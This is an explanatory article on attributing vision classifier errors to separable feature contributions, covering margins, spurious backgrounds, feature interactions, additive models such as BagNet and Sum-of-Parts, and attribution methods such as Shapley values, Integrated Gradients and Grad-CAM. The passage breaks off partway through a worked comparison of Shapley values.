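# Attributing Errors in Vision Model Outputs to Separable Feature Contributions

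## What it means to split a model's output into correct and misleading parts

An image classifier is a program that gives a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "cow", "camel" or "purse". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic operations whose constants have been tuned on labelled examples. Many of their mistakes look half right. A network may respond to the shape of a cow and still output "camel" because the cow stands on sand. An engineer who wants to understand such an error will naturally try to separate the parts of the picture that pushed towards the right answer from those that pushed towards the wrong one. Attribution methods give each part of an input a number for credit or blame. Whether these numbers provide that separation depends on how the network arrives at its answer and on what is being divided.

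### How a picture becomes a score

A photograph enters the network as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. For a list of $K$ classes, the network outputs $K$ real numbers, $z_1$ to $z_K$. The lecture slides of Duke University's *Back-Propagation and Networks for Recognition* call these numbers logits, and the label is simply the class with the largest one. A further function, the softmax, turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1:

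$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

If the picture contains exactly one of the classes, one can read $p_c$ as the probability of class $c$, as the MIT textbook chapter *Object Recognition* does. Softmax keeps the ranking but makes each class's probability depend on the logits of all the classes, so the probability of "cow" can fall because the logit of "camel" rose, even if the logit of "cow" didn't change. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of attribution methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) take the logit of one chosen class, or "class score", as the quantity to explain.

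A vision-language model handles both pictures and text. CLIP, a well-known example, has an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. The original model learned from 400 million image-caption pairs from the web, according to *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (2024). Training moved each image's embedding towards that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. To classify a picture with CLIP, one writes a short caption for every class and picks the class whose caption embedding is closest to the picture's, so CLIP also yields one score per class.

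Models that write captions or answer questions have a different layout. *Towards Efficient Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the standard one, in which a vision encoder compresses the picture into features of small patches, a projector converts these features into input for a language model, and the language model produces the text. Each new word depends on the picture, the user's prompt and the words already written (*Visual Representation Alignment for Multimodal Large Language Models*, 2025).

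### Features, components and baselines

A feature is the unit that receives credit or blame, such as a pixel, a patch, a region like the sand, or a named visual property like "has horns". A component is a part of the network, such as a convolutional filter (a small pattern detector that slides across the picture), a single neuron, or an attention head, which passes information between patches. One can analyze the same error in terms of either features or components. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) argues that feature attribution and component attribution share their core techniques, although they developed in separate research communities.

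An attribution score is a signed number that measures how much a feature or component contributed to one output. A positive score means that the feature raised the output relative to a baseline, and a negative score means that it lowered it. Every method needs a baseline, which is a reference input (or a distribution of inputs) that represents the feature's absence. Sarpong and Commey list the common choices: an input of all zeros, the average of the data, a sample from the training set, or a blurred copy of the picture. The choice changes what the score measures. If the baseline is a blank rectangle, a stretch of sand contributes both its colour and its texture, but if the baseline is a blurred copy of the sand, the colour is already there and only the fine texture can contribute.

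Many methods also satisfy a requirement called completeness. Write $f$ for the score, $x$ for the picture, $x'$ for the baseline and $\phi_i$ for the attribution score of feature $i$. Completeness then requires

$$\sum_i \phi_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

This fixes the total but not how it is divided among the features. Sarpong and Commey also warn about the word "contribution". A feature's causal effect is the change in the prediction that intervening on the feature would produce. Most attribution methods instead compute an association relative to the chosen reference, which is causal only under assumptions that researchers rarely state.

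### Measuring an error against the true label

A class score measures how far a model's output leans towards a class, not whether that class is correct. In an example from *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025), ResNet-18, a small standard classifier, labelled a tiger shark "hammerhead". A heat map of the regions behind that label might lead a user to blame the resemblance between the tiger shark's tail and a hammerhead's. The paper deliberately explains the predicted label, partly because people who use a classifier often have only that label. But the heat map shows only what raised the hammerhead score, so nobody can call the tail misleading without knowing which shark was in the image.

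The quantity that brings in this knowledge is the margin, the score of the correct class $y$ minus the highest score of any wrong class:

$$m = z_y - \max_{k \neq y} z_k$$

The margin is the correct class's logit minus the highest logit among the wrong classes, so it is positive when the label is right and negative when the model errs. A difference is the natural measure because adding the same number to every logit leaves all the softmax probabilities unchanged. The margin equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two classes' probabilities. A feature helps if it raises the margin and misleads if it lowers it, which can differ from its effect on any single class. In a picture of a cow, four legs may raise the scores of "cow" and "camel" equally and leave the margin unchanged. Sand may lower the margin by raising "camel" without changing the score of "cow", which a map for "cow" alone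 would miss. The rival class can also change, since another wrong class may replace "camel" if its score falls far enough.

A margin can be negative just because the picture has too little evidence for the right class, even if nothing in it is misleading. Singla, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, found that a ResNet-50 classifier got 30.85% of the purse pictures wrong in ImageNet, a large standard collection of labelled photographs. Among the pictures with a low value on a feature that appeared to track buckles, the error rate was 41.79%, and this group contained 64% of all the purse errors. A buckle is a good sign of a purse, but in the paper's interpretation the model relies on it too heavily and fails when it is missing. An error caused by a missing buckle can't be traced to a misleading region of the picture.

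The true label is partly a convention. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) shows a photograph with the official label "ski mask", for which "alp" is also an acceptable answer. A model that answered "alp" would have a negative margin against the official label, even though its answer was not false. The model actually answered "ski", which is wrong because there are no skis in the picture.

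### Three meanings of "partly correct"

The example of the cow on the beach comes from a thought experiment in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019). In it, a network is trained on pictures that show most cows in green pastures and most camels in deserts. The network fails on easy pictures of cows on sandy beaches because it could minimise its training error with a simple rule that labels green landscapes as cows and beige landscapes as camels. Sand is then a spurious feature, meaning that it correlates with the label in the training data but is not part of what the label means.

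A network that followed this rule exactly would get nothing right about the animal. A more interesting network responds both to the cow's shape, which raises the margin, and to the sand, which lowers it by more, so the label comes out as "camel". This example is invented, but *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018) opens with photographs that show a similar real case. An automatic tagger lists "cow" for a cow in a pasture but omits it for a cow on a beach, though it does not list "camel" instead.

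Here the output is a single wrong label, so "partly correct" describes the evidence behind its score. *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (2026) reports a jay that a classifier labelled "little blue heron", apparently because of its surroundings. The paper's method produced the phrase "wetland habitat" as an explanation, and most of the training pictures of little blue herons show wetlands. This match makes the background a likely cause of the error but does not prove it. The misleading feature need not be in the background, as the tiger shark's tail shows.

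Errors of this general kind are fairly common, at least by one count. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* collected 1,019 pairs of classes that tend to appear together, and attributed an error to spurious correlation when the wrong prediction and a correct label formed such a pair. By this criterion, spurious correlation accounted for up to 15% of state-of-the-art models' errors on artefacts. The procedure uses only labels and predictions, so it identifies errors that fit the pattern without testing what the network responded to.

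A caption can be partly correct in a more literal sense. Suppose a model describes a photograph as "a dog and a frisbee on a lawn", but the photograph shows a dog and a lawn and no frisbee. The caption contains several claims, and anyone with the photograph can sort them into true and false. A list of tags can be sorted the same way. When a picture may contain several classes at once, MIT's chapter treats the task as $K$ separate yes-or-no questions, and one can check each answer separately.

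A model can also give the right answer for the wrong reason. If the imagined cow is put back in a pasture, the network correctly outputs "cow", but because of the grass. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) averaged CLIP's predictions over all pictures with the same kind of background and found that railway tracks strongly elicited "locomotive" or "bullet train", even when the object in the picture had nothing to do with trains. So when CLIP correctly labels a picture of a locomotive on its tracks, we can't tell from the label alone how much the locomotive contributed. *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition* (2025), which splits CLIP's score into object and context factors, likewise finds that the context part remains nonzero on pictures that contain only background. Ordinary accuracy tests cannot catch this, because they count a correct label as correct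 even when it comes from a shortcut.

These meanings are easily confused, usually because dividing an output is mistaken for dividing its causes. The caption about the dog divides cleanly into a true statement and a false one, but its causes may not be separable. Perhaps the dog's leap, or the word "dog" once written, made "frisbee" likely, in which case both statements share a source. The single word "camel" cannot be divided, though its causes might be. The output for the cow in the pasture contains no error, so only an examination of its causes could reveal a problem.

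### The argument for repair by subtraction

Engineers want to separate the causes of an error because doing so suggests a fix. Singla and colleagues propose masking the buckles in the training pictures of purses, so the model has to learn from the rest of the bag. *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* (2025) compares a network's internal feature map before and after a change that turns a wrong prediction into a right one. It subtracts the two versions in both orders and keeps only the positive values, producing one map of regions that supported the wrong class and another of regions that support the right class. Because of this method, no location can appear in both maps, whatever the network does.

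Removing part of an image can make a model more accurate. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested vision-language models on altered versions of familiar subjects, such as an Adidas-like logo with a fourth stripe, and found that removing the backgrounds raised accuracy by 21.09 percentage points. This is an average over many images, so it does not establish that the rest of any one image made the same contribution after the background was removed as it had before.

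The reasoning that leads from an error to its repair has four premises:

1. *Sum.* The model's score is a sum of one term per feature.
2. *Recovery.* An attribution method recovers those terms.
3. *Labelling.* Each term is correct or misleading on its own.
4. *Removal.* Removing the misleading terms leaves the others as they were.

The conclusion is that one can explain and repair the error by subtraction. In symbols, with the margin as the score, the sum premise amounts to

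$$m(x) = b + \sum_i g_i(x_i)$$

where $b$ is a constant and each term $g_i$ depends on feature $i$ alone. A score of this form is called separable, or additive. Let $P$ be the total of the helpful terms and $N$ the total size of the misleading ones, so that $m = b + P - N$. The model errs when $N$ exceeds $b + P$. The explanation of the error is then the list of terms that make up $N$, and deleting them leaves a margin of $b + P$, which gives the right label provided that this remainder is positive. For the cow on the beach: take out the sand, keep the shape, and "cow" should win.

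Each premise could be false for a different reason. The sum premise is false if the effect of the cow's shape depends on what the cow is standing on. The recovery premise is false if the numbers a method returns differ from the terms in the model's own sum, for instance because they reflect a rule of the method instead. The labelling premise is false if a term's sign does not determine whether its feature is evidence. Grass, for example, raises the "cow" score but is not part of a cow. The removal premise is false if no edit can remove the sand without also disturbing the cow's outline, or if a network retrained without sand responds to that outline differently.

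## When a prediction is a sum of independent contributions

The sum premise requires each feature's term to depend on that feature alone. Almost all the difficulty lies in this requirement, because any total can be written as a sum. A margin of −1 is +1 for the cow's shape and −2 for the sand, but it is equally +3 and −4, or +100 and −101. One of these divisions describes the model only if each term keeps its value when the other feature is removed. The original photograph can't show whether this holds, because it contains both features.

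### A check with four pictures

Call the cow's shape the object and the beach the background. Now make four versions of the photograph: one with both, one with the object alone, one with the background alone and one with neither, using the baseline to fill whatever is missing. Let $f$ be the margin. If $f$ is separable, the object adds the same amount with the beach as without it, so $f(\text{both}) - f(\text{background})$ equals $f(\text{object}) - f(\text{neither})$. Moving everything to one side gives

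$$f(\text{both}) - f(\text{object}) - f(\text{background}) + f(\text{neither}) = 0$$

Conversely, if the left side is zero, $f(\text{both})$ is the sum of a constant, $f(\text{neither})$, and two separate terms, the object's effect and the background's effect. Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, describe the same test geometrically. The left side is zero exactly when the four scores, plotted above the corners of a rectangle, lie on one plane.

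Any nonzero result is the interaction between the two features. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (2021) defines an interaction as any non-additive effect of several features on an outcome, so the term covers much more than multiplication.

Neural networks readily produce interactions. The ReLU, a standard building block, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Tsang and colleagues use the ReLU of a sum, $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$, as their example of a non-additive function. Suppose the cow's shape contributes +1 to the input of a ReLU and the sand contributes −2. The ReLU outputs 1 for the shape alone and 0 for the other three versions, so the check gives 0 − 1 − 0 + 0 = −1. A large network of ReLUs could still have a nearly separable margin if the interactions were small or cancelled out, but its construction doesn't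 guarantee that.

### Three models that make the same mistake

Three hypothetical models each have a margin of 0 for the picture with neither feature and −1 for the full photograph, so all three misclassify the cow as a camel by the same amount.

| Model | Neither | Object alone | Background alone | Both | Interaction | Does deleting the background repair the error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
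| A | 0 | +1 | −2 | −1 | 0 | Yes, the margin becomes +1 |
| B | 0 | −0.5 | −3.5 | −1 | +3 | No, the margin becomes −0.5 |
| C | 0 | +3 | 0 | −1 | −4 | Yes, the margin becomes +3 |

The argument for repair by subtraction assumes that a model works like Model A. In Model A, the shape contributes +1 and the sand contributes −2, whether or not the other is present, so deleting the sand leaves +1, as the sum predicts.

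*How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026), a study of models for tabular data, provides helpful vocabulary for the other two models. A feature's standalone effect is the change it makes when added to the baseline. Its in-context effect is the change it makes when everything else is already present. The interaction is the in-context effect minus the standalone effect. For two features, this is the same as the four-picture check.

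In model B, the cow's shape lowers the margin by 0.5 on an empty background and raises it by 2.5 on sand, so whether the shape is evidence for the correct label depends on the background. The sand lowers the margin by 3.5 on its own but by only 0.5 when the cow is present, so deleting it from the image with the cow recovers too little to correct the error. An engineer who had seen only the beach without the cow would have expected the deletion to recover 3.5.

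Model C might be a network that has learned to classify a large animal on sand as a camel. Sand alone has no effect on the margin, and the cow's shape alone is strong evidence for "cow", but on sand the shape lowers the margin by 1. Deleting the sand corrects the error because the shape and the sand no longer appear together. Deleting the cow would also raise the margin, from −1 to 0. A successful deletion is therefore weak evidence that the deleted part was misleading by itself.

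Oh sorts features by how their two effects compare. By these rules, the shape is "reversed" in both B and C because the context changes the direction of its effect. The sand is "gated" in B, where the cow's presence weakens its effect without reproducing it, and "amplified" in C.

In model C, the contributions of the shape and the sand depend on the order in which we add them to the photograph. Adding the shape first gives +3 for the shape and −4 for the sand. Adding the sand first gives 0 for the sand and −1 for the shape. Both orders give the correct total. In model A, each feature's contribution is the same in either order. Shapley values, which average each feature's contribution over the possible orders, are the same for all three models, as the next section shows.

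Real photographs contain more than two features, so every pair has to pass the check for every combination of the other features. With ten regions there are 45 pairs, and for each pair the other eight regions can be present or absent in 256 combinations. Tsang and colleagues check each pair in only two settings, one with all the other features as they are in the actual picture and one with all of them at the baseline. They justify this by assuming that important interactions don't require a particular mixture of real and baseline features. That is plausible for an empty baseline, though a network might well respond oddly to half-erased pictures.

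The choice of baseline can also hide an interaction. Sand and cow might not interact when the baseline is grey rectangles, but interact strongly when it is a meadow. Oh averages the interaction over many baselines drawn from the training data. Because positive and negative values can cancel in that average, Oh also reports the average absolute value.

### The same features on a different scale

Separability belongs to a score, and the same model has several scores that one might explain. Suppose there are only two classes, "cow" and "camel". The margin is then also called the log-odds of "cow". Let the cow's shape add 2 to the log-odds and the sand subtract 1, starting from 0. These terms add up perfectly. Converting each total into a probability gives:

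| Score | Neither | Shape alone | Sand alone | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds of "cow" | 0 | +2 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Probability of "cow" | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.73 | about 0.08 |

The sand lowers the probability by 23 percentage points on its own and by 15 points when the cow is there. This is because the curve that turns log-odds into probabilities is steepest in the middle and flattens towards 0 and 1, so the same step in log-odds changes the probability by different amounts depending on where it starts.

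Whether features contribute independently depends on the score used to measure the prediction. *Interaction Testing in Variation Analysis* (2024) defines the absence of interaction separately for the logarithm of a probability and for the log-odds. For a model whose log-odds are a weighted sum of its inputs, *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) shows that a feature's Shapley value depends only on that feature on the log-odds scale, but on all the features on the probability scale. On the probability scale, increasing one feature can therefore raise or lower another's Shapley value. So a claim that the shape and the sand contribute independently is incomplete unless it specifies the score.

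With more than two classes, the margin can have an interaction even when every logit is separable, because the rival class can differ between the four versions of the picture. Suppose all logits start at 0, the cow's shape adds 2 to "cow" and 1 to "horse", and the sand adds 3 to "camel". The margin is 0 with neither feature. It is +1 with the shape alone, where the rival is "horse", and −3 with the sand alone and −1 with both, where the rival is "camel". The interaction is −1 − 1 + 3 + 0 = +1.

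One can restore separability by choosing the rival class in advance and explaining the "cow" score minus the "camel" score. But the sum is then no longer enough to tell whether a repair works, because a third class may score higher than both. If the shape had added 2.5 to "horse" instead of 1, deleting the sand would have put "cow" well ahead of "camel", but the model would have output "horse".

### A label is a threshold on the sum

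A user usually sees a label, which changes only when the margin crosses zero. This causes confusion even when the model is exactly additive.

Suppose the cow's shape contributes +1 to the margin, and the sand and a palm tree contribute −0.6 each. The margin is −0.2, so the label is wrong. Removing either the sand or the palm tree raises the margin to +0.4 and corrects the label, so the error can't be attributed to either one alone. If the sand and the palm tree instead contribute −1.5 each, the margin is −2. Removing one of them raises it to −0.5, and the label stays wrong. Checking only whether removing one feature corrects the label would therefore miss both the sand and the palm tree, although each is strong enough to cause an error without the other.

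*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026), a single-author preprint, builds a theory on this kind of arithmetic. It calls the evidence that belongs to the class the "core" and what the first section called a spurious feature a "shortcut". In a simplified linear model, a picture gets the right label exactly when the strengths of the core and the shortcuts that agree with that label add up to more than the strengths of the shortcuts that disagree.

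Alavi then tested how well a real network, a ResNet-18, follows the rule. The network learned to tell cats from dogs in pictures with four artificial marks: a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating. Each mark agreed with the label in 95% of the training pictures. For each picture, Alavi measured the effect of switching one mark at a time, and used these single effects to predict the network's accuracy on groups of pictures with several marks switched. The predictions matched the measured accuracy with an $R^2$ of 0.996, where 1 would be exact.

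This is the best evidence here that a deep network can behave like a sum, though it comes from conditions that favour the result. A program drew the marks, which were independent of one another apart from their shared link to the label. In a photograph of a cow on sand, the sand shares an edge with the cow's outline and changes the light on the animal. The figure also concerns the accuracy of whole groups, so errors in predicting individual pictures could average out.

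The second puzzle appeared in the same experiments. With eight marks instead of four, switching one mark rarely changed the label because the other seven outweighed it. A test that counted label changes detected none of the marks in three of five training runs. Alavi's alternative measured changes in the margin and detected all eight.

Thresholds also distort accuracy figures. In another of Alavi's experiments, a ResNet-50 classified cut-out photographs of birds pasted onto land or water scenes, some with a watermark. It classified 97.3% of the pictures correctly when only the watermark conflicted with the label, 91.9% when only the background did, and 66.5% when both did. The joint loss is much larger than the two separate losses combined, but this can happen without an interaction in the margin. Many pictures may have had enough core evidence to outweigh one misleading term but not two.

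A feature that misleads the network on one picture can support the right answer on another. When Alavi retrained the network on pictures with randomised backgrounds, accuracy on pictures where only the watermark contradicted the label fell from 97.3% to 93.5%. On those pictures, the background had agreed with the label and helped to outweigh the watermark. In the simplified linear theory, the remaining features keep their strengths after such retraining, so removing the background's positive term from the sum can lower accuracy without any interaction between features.

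### Where to cut the picture

Whether a prediction is a sum of independent contributions also depends on how the inputs are grouped. Tsang and colleagues give the function $y = x_1x_2 + x_3$. The effect of $x_1$ depends on $x_2$, so $x_1$ has no separate term, but the function is still the sum of a joint contribution from $x_1$ and $x_2$ and a separate one from $x_3$.

Model A could have the same hidden structure. Suppose the cow's shape adds +1 when the head and body are both visible, and nothing when either is missing. The shape and the sand are still separable, with terms of +1 and −2, but the head and body have an interaction of +1. Someone who divided the photograph into cow and sand could separate the correct evidence from the misleading evidence, but with smaller patches they would find that the correct evidence can't be divided between the head and the body.

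Merging enough features always restores additivity, but it can hide which feature caused the error. If the shape and the sand of model B are put into a single group, its margin becomes a constant plus one term of −1, which contains the whole error without explaining it. Tsang and colleagues merge any interacting pairs that share a feature, so if the head interacts with the body and the body with the sand, all three end up in one group. An engineer needs a grouping coarse enough for its terms to add up but fine enough to keep the cow separate from the beach. Some models have such a grouping, but B and C do not.

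### A network built as a sum of patches

One can design a network to be separable instead of testing a finished one for separability. *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) does this with BagNet, a modified ResNet-50. ResNet-50 gradually combines information from the whole image. BagNet replaces many of its 3 × 3 filters with 1 × 1 filters, which don't mix neighbouring positions, so each final feature depends only on a square of 9, 17 or 33 pixels a side.

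For each square, the network computes 2,048 numbers, and a linear classifier turns them into one logit per class. BagNet then averages these logits over all the squares to get the picture's logits. The margin between two given classes, which is the difference between their logits, is therefore the average of the squares' margins. Each square contributes a signed share of it, and that share doesn't depend on the rest of the picture. The network computes these shares while making its prediction, so estimating them requires no separate method.

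The design ignores spatial arrangement. In Brendel and Bethge's example, a picture of five loose wheels would contain more evidence for "bike" than a normal photograph of a bicycle. BagNet nevertheless performed well for its time. On ImageNet, its top five predictions included the correct label in 87.6% of cases with 33-pixel squares and 80.5% with 17-pixel squares. The second figure is about the level of AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012. A 33-pixel square covers about 2% of a picture 224 pixels wide.

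Errors in such a network can be traced to exact parts of the image. BagNet labelled a picture of a cleaver "granny smith", and the squares with the most evidence for the apple showed the green edges of cucumber pieces. The squares that favoured the apple and those that favoured the cleaver together account for the whole difference between the two logits. BagNet also used fingers against a greenish background as evidence for "tench", a fish that anglers often hold up in photos.

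But the terms in the sum belong to overlapping squares, and an engineer wants separate contributions from the cow and the beach. Along the cow's outline, a single square contains both hide and sand, and its logits can depend on the combination in any way. Brendel and Bethge state the additive property only for changes more than one square's width apart. So even here, the prediction is a sum over squares but may not be a sum of object and background contributions, especially at the boundary where the cow's shape is visible.

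Brendel and Bethge also tested how closely ordinary networks behave like sums. They divided pictures into a grid and replaced spaced-out squares, covering about a quarter of the picture, with their average colour. They then compared the effect on the logit of replacing all these squares at once with the sum of the effects of replacing each one alone. For VGG-16, an older convolutional network, the two agreed closely when the squares were more than about 30 pixels apart. Deeper and more accurate networks showed stronger interactions between squares.

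Their measure of agreement was a correlation, which is a weaker test than the four-picture check. If the joint effect were always half the sum of the separate effects, the correlation would be perfect even though the interaction was large. All the networks compared also date from before vision transformers became common. In a transformer, attention lets distant patches exchange information from the first layer, so there is little reason to expect VGG-16's result to carry over.

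### Sums over learned groups

Restricting a network to fixed squares is a blunt way of making it additive. You, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Sum-of-Parts*, asked what is wrong with the features themselves as units and whether better-chosen groups would help. They study networks of the form

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \theta(x)_i \, h(x_{G_i})$$

Here $G_i$ is a group of features, $h(x_{G_i})$ is the score that the network computes from that group alone, and $\theta(x)_i$ is the group's weight. BagNet has this form, with equal weights and small square image patches as groups. Per-feature models are at the other extreme, with only one feature in each group.

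To measure how badly a division fails, You and colleagues delete a set of features and compare the true drop in the score with the drop that the terms predict. They add up the gaps over all possible sets to get the total deletion error. The insertion error is calculated the same way, but by adding features to an empty input. In *Sum-of-Parts Models*, an earlier version of the work, You, Qu and colleagues point out that a linear model has neither kind of error.

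A sum with one term per feature cannot exactly represent a product of yes-or-no features. Suppose a score is 1 if both the head and the body of a cow are visible and 0 otherwise. Starting from the full picture, deleting the head, the body, or both lowers the score by 1. The two terms would each have to equal 1 and also sum to 1, which is impossible. The smallest possible total absolute error over the three deletions is 1.

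For longer products, You and colleagues use linear programming, a method for optimising under linear constraints, to find a lower bound that no choice of terms can beat. For insertion, they prove a similar bound on the sum of two products that share some features. They computed the bounds for up to 20 features and fitted exponential curves to them. They conjecture that the growth is also exponential beyond that range.

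The total error grows exponentially, but it is summed over all subsets of the features, and the number of subsets doubles with every feature added. The fitted curve for deletion grows by a factor of about 1.94 per feature, so the average error per subset falls slowly. For insertion the factor is only about 1.22. The bounds show that no perfect per-feature division exists for these functions, but they don't show that the typical deletion becomes harder to predict as pictures get larger.

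You et al. prove that for a polynomial whose terms involve $m$ different groups of features, at most $m$ groups are enough for zero insertion and deletion error. The score $x_1x_2 + x_2x_3$, for instance, needs one group with the first two features and another with the last two. The result assumes that someone knows the right groups, and it doesn't limit their size. For a product of all the features, the zero-error solution is a single group that contains everything.

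The groups may also overlap, which matters when separating good evidence from bad. Suppose a margin gains 2 if the cow's head and body are both visible and loses 3 if the body stands on sand. When both conditions hold, the contributions add up to exactly −1, with the first group helpful and the second misleading. The body belongs to both groups, so it can't be classified as either correct or misleading evidence. Deleting the sand leaves +2, while deleting the body removes both terms.

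In the trained system, also called Sum-of-Parts, a group generator produces up to 20 masks, each keeping 20% of the image's patches. A pretrained backbone network with frozen parameters scores the image once through each mask. A group selector then gives each group of patches a weight, often zero, and the output is the weighted sum of the scores. Training adjusts the generator and selector using only the correct labels, so nobody has to mark which patches belong together.

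You and colleagues compared the system with others on ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with outlines of the objects:

| Model | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Backbone, a vision transformer used normally | 0.097 |
| Sum-of-Parts | 0.267 |
| BagNet | 0.501 |

The flexible groups in Sum-of-Parts did much better than BagNet's fixed squares, but Sum-of-Parts still made almost three times as many errors as its own backbone network. We can't attribute the whole difference to additivity, because BagNet has a different, older architecture and Sum-of-Parts gives its backbone only a fifth of the picture at a time. Still, anyone who wants each error broken down into contributions from a list of groups has to accept a model that makes more errors.

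The researchers also used the groups for debugging. Objects were covered by 64.9% of groups for correct predictions and 57.3% for incorrect ones, and the researchers conjecture that relying on the object helps the network avoid spurious background correlations. The difference is in the expected direction but is only 7.6 percentage points. It might also arise because pictures with small or partly hidden objects produce both fewer object groups and more errors. The figures don't identify which group led to a particular error.

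A deeper problem with treating these groups as independent contributions is that the generator computes the masks from the whole picture, and the selector computes each weight by comparing the groups with one another. You et al. tested whether the generator was making the decision itself and encoding it in the shape of the masks. A separate network that received only the masks guessed the label no better than chance. This indicates that the masks don't give away the label, but the weights still depend on everything in the picture.

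Suppose the cow group has a margin of +2 with a weight of 0.4, and the sand group has a margin of −3 with a weight of 0.6. Their contributions, +0.8 and −1.8, sum to −1. Subtracting the sand's contribution gives a predicted margin of +0.8. But the selector's weights always sum to 1, so if the sand is deleted from the photograph and only the cow group remains, its weight rises to 1 and the margin to +2. With the same listed contributions, the selector could instead shift the sand's weight to a group of clouds with a margin of −2. The margin would then be 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4, and the error would persist.

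Sum-of-Parts therefore meets only one of the sum premise's two requirements. Its output is exactly the sum of the terms it reports, but each term can change when another part of the picture does. To find out whether one of its errors separates into contributions from the cow and the beach, an engineer would still have to make the four versions of the photograph and compare the margins.

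## What a signed attribution score can say about an error

An engineer with one misclassified photograph will seldom test every combination of its regions, and will usually use an attribution method instead. The recovery premise holds that the method's scores are the terms of the model's sum. This is largely true when the model is a sum. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) note in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* that the popular method SHAP recovers the coefficients of linear and additive models. For model A, it returns +1 for the cow's shape and −2 for the sand, relative to an empty picture. A model that is not a sum has no such terms to recover, and each method splits the score according to its own rule.

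### How four methods arrive at a score

Occlusion is the simplest method. One covers a region with the baseline, runs the network again and records how much the score drops:

$$\phi_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ without } i)$$

This is the in-context effect from the previous section. A picture divided into a 7 × 7 grid needs 49 extra runs.

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Here the regions are the players and the score is the payoff. Start from the baseline, add the regions one at a time in some order, and note how much the score changes when region $i$ enters. The Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders:

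$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

In this formula, $n$ is the number of regions, $v(S)$ is the score when only the regions in $S$ are visible, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the regions in $S$ come before $i$. With 49 regions there are more than 500 trillion subsets, so programs estimate the sum. SHAP is a family of such programs. KernelSHAP relies on Lundberg and Lee's result that Shapley values solve a weighted linear regression. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) re-examines that result. GradientSHAP uses gradients, which measure how fast the score responds to small changes in the input. According to *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026), this method assumes that features are independent and that the network is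 roughly linear between the baseline and the picture. A linear network is already a sum, so the second assumption comes close to assuming the sum premise.

Integrated Gradients fades the baseline into the photograph along a straight line. At each step it takes the gradient for every pixel, then averages the gradients and multiplies by the pixel's total change:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\,d\alpha$$

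The small changes along the way add up to the total change in the score, so the method is complete. A region's score is the sum of its pixels' scores.

Grad-CAM works on a late layer of a convolutional network, which holds many feature maps. Each map is a coarse grid of numbers that measure how strongly one pattern is present at each position. Grad-CAM computes the gradient of the class score with respect to every position in a map and averages these gradients to get the map's weight. It then adds up the weighted maps, replaces negative totals with zero and enlarges the result to cover the image. Because negative totals become zero, a standard Grad-CAM map for "cow" cannot show anything that lowered the "cow" score.

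The map can be complete if it keeps its negative values. ResNet-50 averages its last feature maps and applies a linear classifier, so the unclipped map for that layer sums to the logit minus a constant. But each position in the map combines information from a large part of the photograph, so the value over the sand may depend on the cow.

### Class score, margin or loss

The same error looks quite different depending on which quantity a method explains. Suppose model A gets its margin from two logits that both start at 0. The cow's shape adds 2 to "cow" and 1 to "camel", since the two animals look somewhat alike, and the sand adds 2 to "camel". The Shapley values are:

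| Explained quantity | Cow's shape | Sand |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of "cow" | +2 | 0 |
| Logit of "camel", the predicted class | +1 | +2 |
| Margin | +1 | −2 |
| Loss | −0.60 | +1.22 |

As in the first section, a map for "cow" alone misses the sand. A map for "camel" gives positive scores to both the animal and the sand, so a user might conclude that the animal's shape was part of the mistake. With occlusion, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients, scores for the margin are easy to compute because the score for a difference of two logits is the difference of their scores, provided that the rival class stays fixed. Standard Grad-CAM loses this property when it clips negative values, so one has to explain "camel" minus "cow" directly to see the sand.

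Training reduces the loss, which is usually the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability. Like the margin, the loss takes the true label into account, but a positive score means the feature hurt the prediction. With two classes, the loss equals $\log(1 + e^{-m})$, where $m$ is the margin. Because this formula is nonlinear, features interact in model A's loss even though they don't interact in its margin. The same happened with probability in the previous section.

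The choice between explaining one logit and explaining the difference between two matters most when two classes nearly tie. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) uses a photograph of a dog and a cat for which a vision transformer gives "basenji" a logit of 8.14 and "Siamese cat" 7.59. The baseline replaces each patch with its average colour, and the paper found it class-neutral to within 0.01 logits. An explanation of the dog logit could leave out the cat, but an explanation of the dog's lead of only 0.55 has to count the cat as evidence against the dog.

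### Three errors with the same scores

Let the margin be the explained quantity again and return to models A, B and C from the previous section, whose margins all go from 0 to −1. With only two features there are two orders, so the Shapley value is the average of the standalone and the in-context effect. For the cow's shape this gives

- model A: (1 + 1) / 2 = +1
- model B: (−0.5 + 2.5) / 2 = +1
- model C: (3 − 1) / 2 = +1

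and for the sand

- model A: (−2 − 2) / 2 = −2
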